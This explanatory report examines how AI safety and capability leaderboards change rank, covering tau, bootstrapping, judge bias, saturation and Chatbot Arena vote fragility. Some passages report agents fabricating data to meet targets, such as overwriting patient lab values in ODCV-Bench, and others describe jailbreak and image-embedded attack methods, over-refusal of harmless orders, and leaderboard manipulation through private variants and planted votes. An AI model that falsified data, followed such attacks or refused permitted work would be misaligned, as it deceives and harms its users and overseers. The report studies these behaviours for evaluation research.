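# Stability and sudden change in AI model rankings on safety benchmarks

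## What a safety ranking is and what can make it move

An AI safety leaderboard is a published and updated list that ranks AI models, or the companies that make them, by how safely they behave on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed procedure, made up of tasks, rules and a way of scoring, that researchers apply to several models to compare them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks concerned with preventing harm from AI systems. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that regulators, researchers and the firms that build on AI models increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence of how a system behaves.

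People who rely on a safety ranking want it to change when the models' safety changes and otherwise stay the same. Ranking stability is how much the order of the models, as opposed to their scores, stays the same between two dates or two ways of measuring. Rankings do change, sometimes a lot in a single update, and quite often when no model on the list has become any safer or more dangerous.

### How a safety score comes about

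*HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used a fairly typical pipeline to rank 24 models on five existing benchmarks, which cover harms such as violence, fraud and harassment. Each model responds to prompts, such as a request for an email that tricks a named person into clicking a link. On four of the benchmarks, two other AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, score each response for harm. The fifth is a multiple-choice test of social bias, so a program can check the answers. The team averaged the two scores for each response, took the mean over all five benchmarks, and ranked the models on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means safer. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first.

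The judge, which may be a person or an AI model, decides whether a response counts as harmful, correct or acceptable. A well-behaved model isn't necessarily a useful judge. When the same team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge another model's harmful responses, it returned a usable verdict on only 72.8% of them. Refusals to grade harmful text caused most of the judging failures the team encountered.

Many safety leaderboards report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests on which a model gives harmful help within a stated number of attempts. The attack is usually a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse. The number of attempts can greatly change the rate. If a request has a chance p of succeeding on any one try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues,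 2026) applies this formula to a published study that allowed 392 tries per request, where a 1% chance on each try becomes a 98% chance overall. Two leaderboards could therefore report 1% and 98% for the same model because they allow different numbers of attempts.

### Counting failures instead of successes

A high score on a capability benchmark is fairly direct evidence of what a model can do, because the model had to solve the problems to get it. A safety benchmark is a search for failures, so a low failure count could mean either that the model is safe or that the search was weak.

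Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a set of harmful requests, then gave them prompts from the same benchmark with machine-generated additions meant to get past the safeguards. Scores fell by 25.9% on average, which is evidence that the original requests had missed some unsafe behaviour. The team therefore declined to designate any model as safe, however high it ranked. Most benchmarks are also narrow in scope. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 and found that 81% test only for known risks fixed in advance, while just two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen.

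A high failure count can also mislead, because a test may count helpful answers to acceptable prompts as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful prompts about political activities from a published test with the company policy that the prompts were meant to breach. Answering one of the ten would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were fine.

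A failure rate does not directly measure actual harm. In the review by Yu and colleagues, 79% of benchmarks reduce safety to a pass or fail rate, so a tasteless joke and usable weapons advice may count equally. A failure rate on chosen prompts also doesn't show how often harm will occur in use, which depends on how often people send such prompts. After accounting for this, Yu and colleagues found that systems with similar scores could differ about tenfold in implied risk.

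### How much has an order moved?

Kendall's tau is the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree. It uses every pair of models that appears in both rankings. Tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1.

Suppose a leaderboard runs Ash, Birch, Cedar, Dogwood in January and Ash, Cedar, Dogwood, Birch in February. Of the six possible pairs of models, four keep their order, because Ash is still ahead of the other three and Cedar is still ahead of Dogwood. The other two pairs reverse, because Birch used to lead Cedar and Dogwood and now trails both. Tau is therefore (4 − 2)/6, or 0.33, a low value produced by one model dropping two places. Tau is coarse on short lists, where swapping two neighbours in an otherwise unchanged ranking lowers it by 0.33 with four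 models but only about 0.01 with twenty. It also gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, although readers usually care more about the top.

Kaiyom and colleagues, for example, tested the same nine models on plain and altered prompts. Nine models form 36 pairs. In a count from their published scores, 7 of those pairs reverse between the two prompt sets, which gives a tau of 0.61. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first on both sets, but GPT-4 Turbo falls from third to sixth and the small Llama 3 8B climbs from sixth to third.

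Some of those reversals may mean very little, since the models in third, fourth and fifth place on the altered prompts scored 0.630, 0.625 and 0.622. Statisticians use the bootstrap to check whether gaps like these would persist with a different sample of prompts. They redraw the test items at random many times, with repeats allowed, and see how often a score or the order changes.

Suppose two models, Ash and Birch, answer the same 100 requests. Ash gives harmful help on 4 and Birch on 7, with no request in common, so Ash looks safer. To test how stable that order is, we can draw 100 requests at random from the original 100, putting each one back before the next draw, and count the failures again. Over many such redraws, Birch comes out safer about 14% of the time, and the two tie in another 8%. Most researchers want something like 95% consistency before they call a difference real, so Ash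 and Birch are in a statistical tie, meaning that their order could be due to chance. With 1,000 requests and the same failure rates, Birch would tie or beat Ash in fewer than one redraw in 300.

Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *MS MARCO*, ran this check on two real leaderboards that ranked search methods, not safety. In 1,000 redraws, the top entry kept first place 72.7% of the time on one list and 91.2% on the other. The order was less reliable further down. On the second list, the fifth and sixth entries were nearly tied, with average ranks of 5.1 and 5.4. Craswell and colleagues still concluded that the leaders weren't there by luck, and their results support that.

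The bootstrap accounts only for the chance selection of test items, but models' answers also vary from one run to the next. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen, Zaharia and Zou put the same questions to the same model versions twice and found disagreement rates of 2.8% and 7.0%. When neighbouring models on a leaderboard are a point apart, this variation alone can change their order.

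### Five things that can change an order

Chance aside, an order can change because:

1. new models enter the list;
2. a listed model changes under the same name;
3. the test changes;
4. the judge or the scoring rule changes;
5. a failure comes to light that earlier testing missed.

A revision is any change to a published score or order that isn't caused by a new entry. Most revisions come from changes in the measurement or the evidence. A revision reflects a change in a listed model's behavior only when the model itself has changed but kept the same name.

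New entries are the easiest cause of rank changes to correct for. If a new model, Elm, enters in first place, Ash, Birch, Cedar and Dogwood each drop one rank, and a reader who follows only Ash sees a decline. But the original four are still in the same order relative to one another, so tau among them is still 1. Comparisons over time should therefore use only the models present on both dates.

Changes under the same name are harder to track because outsiders often can't see them. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates cases where the provider keeps the model but changes how it delivers it from cases where the provider puts a different model behind the old name. Abraham and Bucknall found in DeepSeek's release notes that the name deepseek-chat, which developers use to reach the company's model, covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. They also found that none of the nine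 providers they examined lets outsiders verify that the model now on offer is the one in the published safety evaluation.

A model's safety score can change greatly while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, and counted good behaviours (such as pushing back) and bad ones (such as feeding the delusion). In August 2025, a model offered under a ChatGPT-5 name showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour as good. In October, under the same name and with the same 14 opening prompts, the ratio was about the reverse. An older model, GPT-4o, scored much the same on both dates, which makes it less likely that the test itself had changed. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large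 reversal. A leaderboard that tests each model only once, at release, would have missed the change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) repeatedly measured the probabilities that models assign to their next words. In the second half of 2025, it detected changes in models from several providers whose names had stayed the same, including one in xAI's Grok 4 and one in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. Such changes don't necessarily affect safety. The study attributes one of them to a probably superficial change in how the system splits text into pieces.

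A test can change in its prompts, as with the nine models above, or in how it accesses the model. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as on the chat website. Researchers usually test it through the API, but most people use it on the website.

The judge can reorder models even when it is equally accurate on all of them. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

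TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the model's true rate of harmful responses, TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Their figures imply that on the first model it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives a measured rate of 46%. On the second it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, which gives 60%. The leaderboard shows a gap of 14 points between two equally unsafe models. More prompts won't help, and a bootstrap would only make everyone surer of the wrong order. This does occur in practice: Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two different judges often mistook one distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

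Finally, a ranking can move when people discover a failure that a model already had. A rare failure is one so infrequent that a test of ordinary size will probably not show it. A model that fails on one request in a thousand has about a 90% chance of showing no failures in a test of 100 requests, though such a result does put some limit on how high the true failure rate can be. When a larger test or public use reveals the failure, the model's rank may drop suddenly even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

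### Long calm or steady change

Two broad accounts describe how safety rankings behave over time. One is that a ranking holds for long periods and then shifts abruptly because of a discrete event, such as a new test version, a new judge, or an incident. Evaluators who adopt one another's verdicts could strengthen this pattern, as in the information cascades that economists study. The other account is that models and measurements change slightly all the time, and rankings only seem to jump because people check them infrequently.

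Research on other rankings gives the steady account some initial support. In *Dynamics of ranking*, Iñiguez, Pineda and colleagues (2021) followed 30 rankings of things as different as universities, companies, words and sports players. The rate at which items entered and left a list was strikingly constant over time, even where shocks might have disturbed it. In most of the lists, items drifted slowly past their neighbours, but in a few, such as the daily popularity of software projects, they made large jumps. When the team removed some of the snapshots, each remaining update showed more change because the gaps between them were longer, but the rate of replacement per unit of time stayed about the same. Even the large jumps were single items moving at a regular rate, which is different from a whole list reordering after a quiet year.

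The two accounts predict different patterns in a series of monthly rankings. If rankings are usually stable and occasionally jump, tau between consecutive months should almost always be near 1, with an occasional deep drop that coincides with an event that can be dated. Two rankings from the same stable period should agree whether they are one month or six months apart, while rankings on either side of a jump should differ by about the same amount however close together they are. If change is steady, tau between consecutive months should stay a little below 1, with no outliers. It should fall gradually as the gap between rankings widens, so January's ranking should resemble February's more than April's, and April's more than July's. Publishing the same list twice a year would then show larger changes of roughly similar size each time.

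It is hard to tell from a leaderboard alone whether safety scores changed suddenly or gradually, for two reasons. First, the ranking can flip suddenly while the scores move smoothly. If Birch improves by one point a month and Ash stands still, the ranking doesn't change until Birch passes Ash, so it helps to track the gaps between scores as well as the ranks. Second, a leaderboard that comes out twice a year provides only four observations in two years. Statisticians have worked on separating jumps from continuous movement in share prices, but the test in *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (2009) assumes a large number of observations. With only four, the size of a change is weak evidence of whether it was sudden or gradual. Scores from the months between updates, or a dated change of test, judge or model, are better evidence.

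## Short leads and thin margins on capability leaderboards

Two capability leaderboards provide a baseline for comparison with the safety rankings. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, ranks models by the votes of people who compare pairs of answers. The top-ranked model changes often on both, and some of the changes have little to do with how good the models are.

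### When a benchmark runs out of room

Capability benchmarks wear out. Once the best models all score near the top, the differences between them become too small to measure, and researchers call the benchmark saturated. Epoch AI, the research organisation that publishes the index, fits a logistic curve to each benchmark, which makes the problem easy to see. Such a curve has the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

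where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose an invented benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, and three models, Ash, Birch and Cedar, have capabilities of 176, 180 and 184. Their expected scores are 97.3%, 98.2% and 98.8%. If the test has 500 questions, chance will put two neighbours in the wrong order roughly one time in six. If a benchmark of difficulty 180 replaces it, the same models should score about 40%, 50% and 60%, and neighbours will swap less than once in a thousand tests. The switch may abruptly change the published order, even though the models are the same. The new test may also require somewhat different skills, which could change the order too.

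*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how common saturation is among 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, the study divided the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by the statistical uncertainty of that gap to get a ratio, R. Its saturation index, e^(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the uncertainty. On this index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation (0.7 or more), including 14 at 0.9 or above.

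The number 29 depends a good deal on how Akhtar and colleagues counted questions. To keep a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, they treated a test of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the leader scores 92% and the fifth model 90% on a test of 10,000 questions. Treated as 100 questions, the test gets an index of 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000, the index is practically zero, and a bootstrap would show a clear gap. When the team used the full number of questions, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, although the order from most to least saturated changed little. The top models' scores are therefore close together on the 29 benchmarks, but some of those models may still be distinguishable.

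Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that prompt choice and incidental differences in set-up can matter as much as the gaps between top models, and a longer test doesn't remove those effects. They also cite a review of 445 benchmark articles in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so most of the articles give readers little help in judging whether a lead is real or due to chance.

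A benchmark's age has a weaker effect on saturation than one might expect. Akhtar and colleagues found that 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that could be due to chance. Benchmarks with secret questions were no less saturated than public ones, but the sample included only four with secret questions. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, though the formula for saturation partly guarantees this because it assigns them less uncertainty.

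Models' scores can also bunch together well below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. A new kind of model may then spread them out again. Sometimes flaws in the test cause the bunching, as with the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where some checks reject correct solutions.

### One score from many benchmarks

The Epoch index avoids saturation by combining benchmarks. Most models have scores on several benchmarks, and these sets overlap, so a single statistical fit can estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty. A hard new benchmark extends the scale upward without requiring a new ranking. Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and it requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model. The scale has no maximum, and ten points should represent the same amount of progress anywhere on it.

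GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Claude 3 Opus ended that run in February 2024 and that the lead then changed 17 times by mid-2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months.

A rough check suggests that first place on this index has changed at a fairly regular pace since early 2024, rather than in bursts separated by long gaps. The 17 changes in about 28 months average one every seven weeks, which is also the median. If leaders had been replaced at random moments at that rate, the median lead would have been nearer five weeks, and the longest of the 17 would typically have lasted almost six months. The actual leads were more even than that. GPT-4's year at the top does look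 like a long gap between changes, but it is a single case.

The gaps between successive leaders are small. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score on Epoch's index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, the best score rises about two points in seven weeks. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 overtook GPT-5.5 Pro, which was listed at 160, by one point, according to the news site ProPakistani. When the index launched, five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR, so one point would still correspond to tasks about 15% longer.

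Capability has risen quite smoothly even as the leader has changed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method behind the index, found that estimated capability rose in a straight line over time, even though the fit uses no information about dates. The line became nearly twice as steep in 2024. The leader can therefore change suddenly while the best score rises only a point or two at a time.

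Old scores can also change without a retest, because Epoch AI refits all the models and benchmarks together whenever new results come in. If several new models that are mediocre elsewhere do well on a benchmark that had seemed hard, the fit will lower that benchmark's estimated difficulty, and the scores of older models that did well on it will fall a little. Epoch AI describes such shifts as slight, but a slight shift may reverse a one-point lead. A refit could therefore add or remove a change of leader in the historical record, which is a revision in the sense used here, so the count of 17 is probably not final.

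### Ranking by votes

On Chatbot Arena a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. A plain count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so the Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports and games. Each model gets a positive strength, π, and the chance that A beats B is

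P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

The fitted strengths are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. If Ash has a strength of 3 and Birch 1.5, Ash should win 3/4.5, or 67%, of their votes. If Cedar has a strength of 1, Birch should beat Cedar 60% of the time and Ash should beat Cedar 75% of the time, even if Ash and Cedar have never been compared. If θ is the logarithm of π, the formula becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ_A − θ_B))), which is the same curve as Epoch AI's, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. The Arena rescales θ to produce its published scores, which leaves the order unchanged.

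It takes many votes to rank two closely matched models. If one model is 5% stronger than another, it should win 51.2% of their contests, and telling that apart from an even match at the usual 95% confidence level would take around 6,500 direct votes. The best-studied Arena dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models, or about 1,800 per model against all opponents combined. Indirect comparisons add some information, but hardly enough to separate models that close.

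First place on the Arena has at times changed faster than on the Epoch index. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a Gemini model took the lead on November 14, 2024, a version of ChatGPT-4o took it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model took it on the 21st. No company develops a new model in a week. Singh and colleagues infer that Google was probably testing several versions at once.

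### How few votes decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined how few votes would have to be removed to change the leader. In the dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two (0.003%) was enough. The top two models were both preview versions of GPT-4. The second-placed one had lost a vote to each of Vicuna-13b and StripedHyena-Nous-7B, which ranked 43rd and 45th, and it came first when those two votes were removed. Such upsets strongly affect the ranking because the formula gives the stronger model a very high chance of winning.

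Huang and colleagues chose those votes to disrupt the ranking as much as possible. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two models, removed the most influential ones, and recalculated the full ranking to confirm the change. Removing votes at random had much less effect. When they removed a random 1% of the votes, about 575, the leader kept first place in 77 of 100 trials. When they removed a random 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of trials. In the eight other datasets they tested, removing a random 1% never changed the leader.

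Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also chose votes for maximum effect, but tried reversing and adding votes as well as removing them. On the same 57,477 votes, three reversals, five removals or nine additions changed the leader. On each of the major crowd-voted leaderboards, at least one of these methods changed the leader by altering fewer than 1% of the votes. They needed five removals where Huang needed two, which suggests that such counts depend on details of the method, so the counts can't be taken as exact minimums.

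The overall order barely changed. After 30 reversals chosen to disturb it as much as possible, Kendall's tau between the old and new orders was still about 0.985, which for 64 models means about 15 reversed pairs out of 2,016. After 30 random changes, tau stayed close to 1. Anyone who tracks only the leader will think this ranking fragile, even though tau shows almost no change.

One response to both studies is to treat models this close as statistical ties and show them that way on the leaderboard. LMArena already publishes ranks that do this. It bootstraps a confidence interval around each score, and a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own, so models with overlapping intervals can share first place. Huang and colleagues found that this helps but doesn't solve the problem, because removing 29 votes, only 0.05% of the total, was enough to change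 the set of models in first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, in which two neighbouring models have to trade places with no overlap between their intervals. That took 13 times as many changes, on average, as a simple swap.

The reply is mostly right. Nobody has shown that worst-case losses happen by accident, and the basketball data in Huang's study were also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. Almost any ranking of this kind is sensitive when competition at the top is close. But better data does help. The most robust set of human votes on AI models came from MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. Changing its leader required removing 2.74% of the votes, though it covered only six models.

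Worst-case results matter more if someone tries to manipulate the leaderboard. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Arena's ranking.

### Private variants and missing models

Companies can also rise in the rankings without breaking the rules. Singh and colleagues analysed 2 million Arena contests involving 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025, and found that a few companies could test many unnamed variants of a model and publish only the one they preferred. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena.

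Picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates a model's ability, even when the variants are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling the Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap. With that much uncertainty, a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 22 points above its true level. Real variants differ, which raises the potential gain. Two versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The team's simulations are less useful as evidence of the gain's size, because the paper puts it at about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

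LMArena rejected the charge of unfairness, replying that any company may submit as many variants as it likes and that scores for models the public can't use would serve no purpose. This answers the complaint about access, at least if smaller developers know about the option, though Singh and colleagues saw no private variants from academic laboratories. Choosing the best-scoring variant still inflates its score, whoever does the testing. The inflation shrinks if the chosen model then collects new votes under its public name, because those votes weren't used to choose it.

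New votes correct a model's score only if the released model is the one that earned it. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, held second place on the Arena. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. The drop came from ranking a different model under the same name, not from any decline in Maverick.

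Companies can also train models specifically for the Arena. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, and that 7% of the prompts from December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in how much Arena data they saw. An AI then judged the copies' answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts against those of a fixed opponent. The win rate rose from 23.5% for the copy trained with no Arena data to 49.9% for the copy trained with 70% Arena data. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. A company with more of this data could therefore rise in the Arena rankings without building a better model for other purposes.

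Of the 243 public models, 205 had also almost stopped appearing in contests without any notice to their makers, while the official list of retired models had 47 names. These removals affect the scores of the remaining models, because the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every contest tests the same thing. But the share of Arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. A retired model's results come from the older mix of prompts, and they still influence the scores of every model it played. In a simulation with four models and a shifting mix of tasks, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final order completely.

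Using real votes, Oyarhoseini and colleagues removed the most influential of 64 models, along with the 6% of votes that involved it. Twenty-eight models changed rank, one of them by ten places. On a leaderboard built from head-to-head contests, removing one model can change the order of the rest, so comparing only the models present on both dates is not enough, as it would be on an ordinary benchmark.

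## The same safety test on successive models

One way to rule out changes in the test is to give the same prompts to a company's old model and its successor. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) does this with four families of models that accept both text and images. The three researchers work at Appen, which supplies data for training and testing AI. For the study, 26 professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half the prompts are plain text, and the other half make the same requests with an image, for instance by putting the harmful words inside the picture.

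The older models were Claude Sonnet 3.5, GPT-4o, Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus and Mistral's Pixtral 12B. The newer ones were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Qwen Omni and Pixtral Large. Human annotators who didn't know which model had written a response rated it from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). They gave 82,256 ratings in all, an average of at least a dozen per response. The published attack success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so even mild harm counts as a success. The table gives these rates, along with the share of ratings at 3 (moderately harmful) or above, calculated from the published counts.

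| Family | Any harm, older model | Any harm, newer model | Moderate harm or worse, older | Moderate harm or worse, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9% | 19% | 5.7% | 8.2% |
| GPT | 19% | 27% | 15.2% | 12.7% |
| Qwen | 39% | 34% | 30.9% | 26.9% |
| Pixtral | 62% | 55% | 53.4% | 43.4% |

Claude is the safest family and Pixtral the least safe in both generations, and all six pairs of families keep their order, so Kendall's tau is 1. But the gaps shrank a lot. On the any-harm measure, Claude's lead over Pixtral fell from 53 points to 36, and GPT's lead over Qwen fell from 20 to 7. Tau doesn't reflect this narrowing because it measures only order, but another 13-point drop in GPT's lead would put Qwen ahead.

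GPT's lead over Qwen shrank only on prompts with images, where it fell from 38 points to 8. On text-only prompts, GPT-4o and Qwen VL Plus were nearly tied, at 30% and 31%. Their successors are 7 points apart.

The paper's main text gives the changes as +8% for GPT and +10% for Claude, but these are percentage points. In relative terms, GPT's rate rose by about two fifths and Claude's doubled. The main text also gives much lower rates than the appendix for some older models, such as under 3% for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would imply rises of at least 16 points for Claude and about 21 for GPT. The appendix rates, which this report uses, fit the stated changes and the counts of ratings much better. They still don't match the counts exactly, since the counts put Claude Sonnet 3.5 at 10.7%, which would make Claude's rise 8.5 points.

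### Refusals and mild harm

Much of GPT's apparent decline comes from a change in how it refuses requests. Annotators flagged a stock refusal, such as "I can't help with that", in 63% of the ratings for GPT-4o and 0.4% of those for GPT-5. A stock refusal always gets the lowest harm rating. A model that answers carefully is more likely to write something an annotator finds slightly harmful, and the share of "mildly harmful" ratings for GPT rose from 4% to 14%. Ratings of moderate harm or worse fell, with "extremely harmful" ones dropping from 5.2% to 1.4%. Whether GPT-5 is less safe than GPT-4o on this test therefore depends on how much mild harm matters, while Claude got worse on both measures.

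Which lead shrank also depends on the measure. If only moderate harm or worse counts, tau is still 1, but GPT's lead over Qwen barely changes, from 16 points to 14, while Claude's lead over GPT falls by about half, from 9.5 points to 4.5.

Ford and colleagues attribute Claude's low harm scores to frequent refusals, but their counts don't support this. GPT-4o gave stock refusals almost five times as often as Claude Sonnet 3.5, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still ranked first even though it gave almost none. Claude may well refuse at greater length, which annotators wouldn't have flagged.

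The two generations are also hard to compare because they apparently had entirely different raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, and the statistical analysis lists 29 raters in total. If the second panel was stricter about mild harm, that could account for part of the rise in Claude's and GPT's rates, but it couldn't explain why Qwen and Pixtral improved. The difference in raters matters less for the order within each generation, because the same panel rated all four models.

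### Nine pairs of agents

The pattern is less clear across a larger set of model families. Li, Fung and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, tested models as agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. The benchmark, ODCV-Bench, has 40 scenarios in which a performance target conflicts with a rule. In one, an agent has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify and another 25 fall just outside the limit on a lab result. MiniMax-M2.7 called the 25 results data entry errors and overwrote them with invented values.

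Each scenario comes in two versions, one that orders the agent to reach the target and one that only states the target and what depends on it. A panel of four AI models scored each run from 0 to 5, and any score a model gave its own run was excluded. A median of 3 or more counted as misconduct. The team tested nine models and their predecessors on the same scenarios, with the same panel.

| Family | Misconduct, older model | Misconduct, newer model | Change in points |
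|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | −1.3 |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | +14.9 |
| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | −5.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | +1.2 |
| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% | −6.7 |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% | +4.5 |
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | +22.8 |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | −6.6 |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | −11.8 |

Of the 36 pairs of families, 31 keep their order, four reverse and one ends in a tie, which gives a tau of 0.75. Grok's fall from seventh place to last accounts for two of the four reversals. GPT shows the same pattern as in the Appen data, but more strongly. Its misconduct rate more than tripled but it stayed second, while its lead over third-placed GLM shrank from 24 points to under 4.

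Misconduct fell in five families and rose in four. Li and colleagues bootstrapped the scenarios to see which changes could be due to chance, and only the increases for Grok and GPT clearly weren't. The average rate over the nine families rose by only about one point, and the average severity score fell in seven of them, clearly so for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini, so the results don't show that agents are generally getting worse. With 40 invented scenarios, the test can reliably detect only large changes within a family.

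### Average improvement and single regressions

Results also rose and fell across a longer series of models from one company. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models. A program started from the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public benchmark, then repeatedly altered and recombined its attacks and kept the ones that worked best. The search procedure was the same for every model, but the attacks it produced differed. An AI judge decided which responses were harmful. The attack success rate was 21.3% for the first Gemma, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4.

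Mitra ran the search three times on each model, and every run on Gemma 3 found more harm than any run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. This suggests a real difference, but with only three runs per model, chance alone would separate two models this cleanly in 2 of the 20 possible groupings, or one time in ten. The original requests, without any search, also produced a peak at Gemma 3, with rates of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6% across the successive models. Gemma 3 was the first of the family to accept images, and Mitra suspects that the redesign disturbed its safety training, though the data can't show this.

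The recovery in Gemma 4 was uneven. The success rate for cybercrime requests fell from 83% to 2%, but for misinformation the rate was still 53%, compared with 17% in Gemma 2.

An earlier version of the study counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack. Mitra later required that the response also be harmful. Attack success rates fell by between half and two thirds, but the four models stayed in the same order.

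The best evidence for improvement over time comes from Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*. They tested 72 models released between January 2024 and April 2026 on 270 harmful orders for a hospital robot, such as an order to ignore an emergency alarm. Each model wrote a plan of action for a simulated patient room, and an AI judge checked the result against a code of medical ethics. The average model broke the code on 54% of the orders. Newer models broke it less often, with a Spearman correlation of −0.61 between release date and violation rate. Spearman's correlation compares two rankings on the same scale as tau.

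The correlation is weaker within each of the two main kinds of model, at −0.40 for proprietary models, which people can use only through a company's service, and −0.46 for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The overall correlation is probably stronger partly because proprietary models were both much safer and newer on average. Nakao and Takemoto found that violations declined consistently for Claude and GPT, but more weakly or unevenly for Gemini and Qwen.

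Some of this improvement may just be caution. Among the seven Claude models, those with fewer violations also refused harmless orders more often (correlation −0.89), and Claude Opus 4.6 refused a third of them. This link did not appear across all 72 models.

An average trend of this size is compatible with many regressions. Nakao and Takemoto fitted a statistical model to data on 45 open-weight systems to separate the effect of release date from that of size. In their model, a system released one standard deviation later (the typical spread of release dates in the sample) than another of the same size should have a violation rate 13 points lower. But individual systems typically deviate from the trend by about 15 points in either direction. If those deviations are independent and follow a bell curve, the newer system will be worse about 27% of the time. For two systems a quarter as far apart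 in time, the expected reduction is only 3 points, and the newer one will be worse about 44% of the time. Successive models from one company probably deviate from the trend in similar ways, which would make regressions somewhat rarer. Even so, four increases in nine pairs is roughly what steady improvement with this much scatter would produce.

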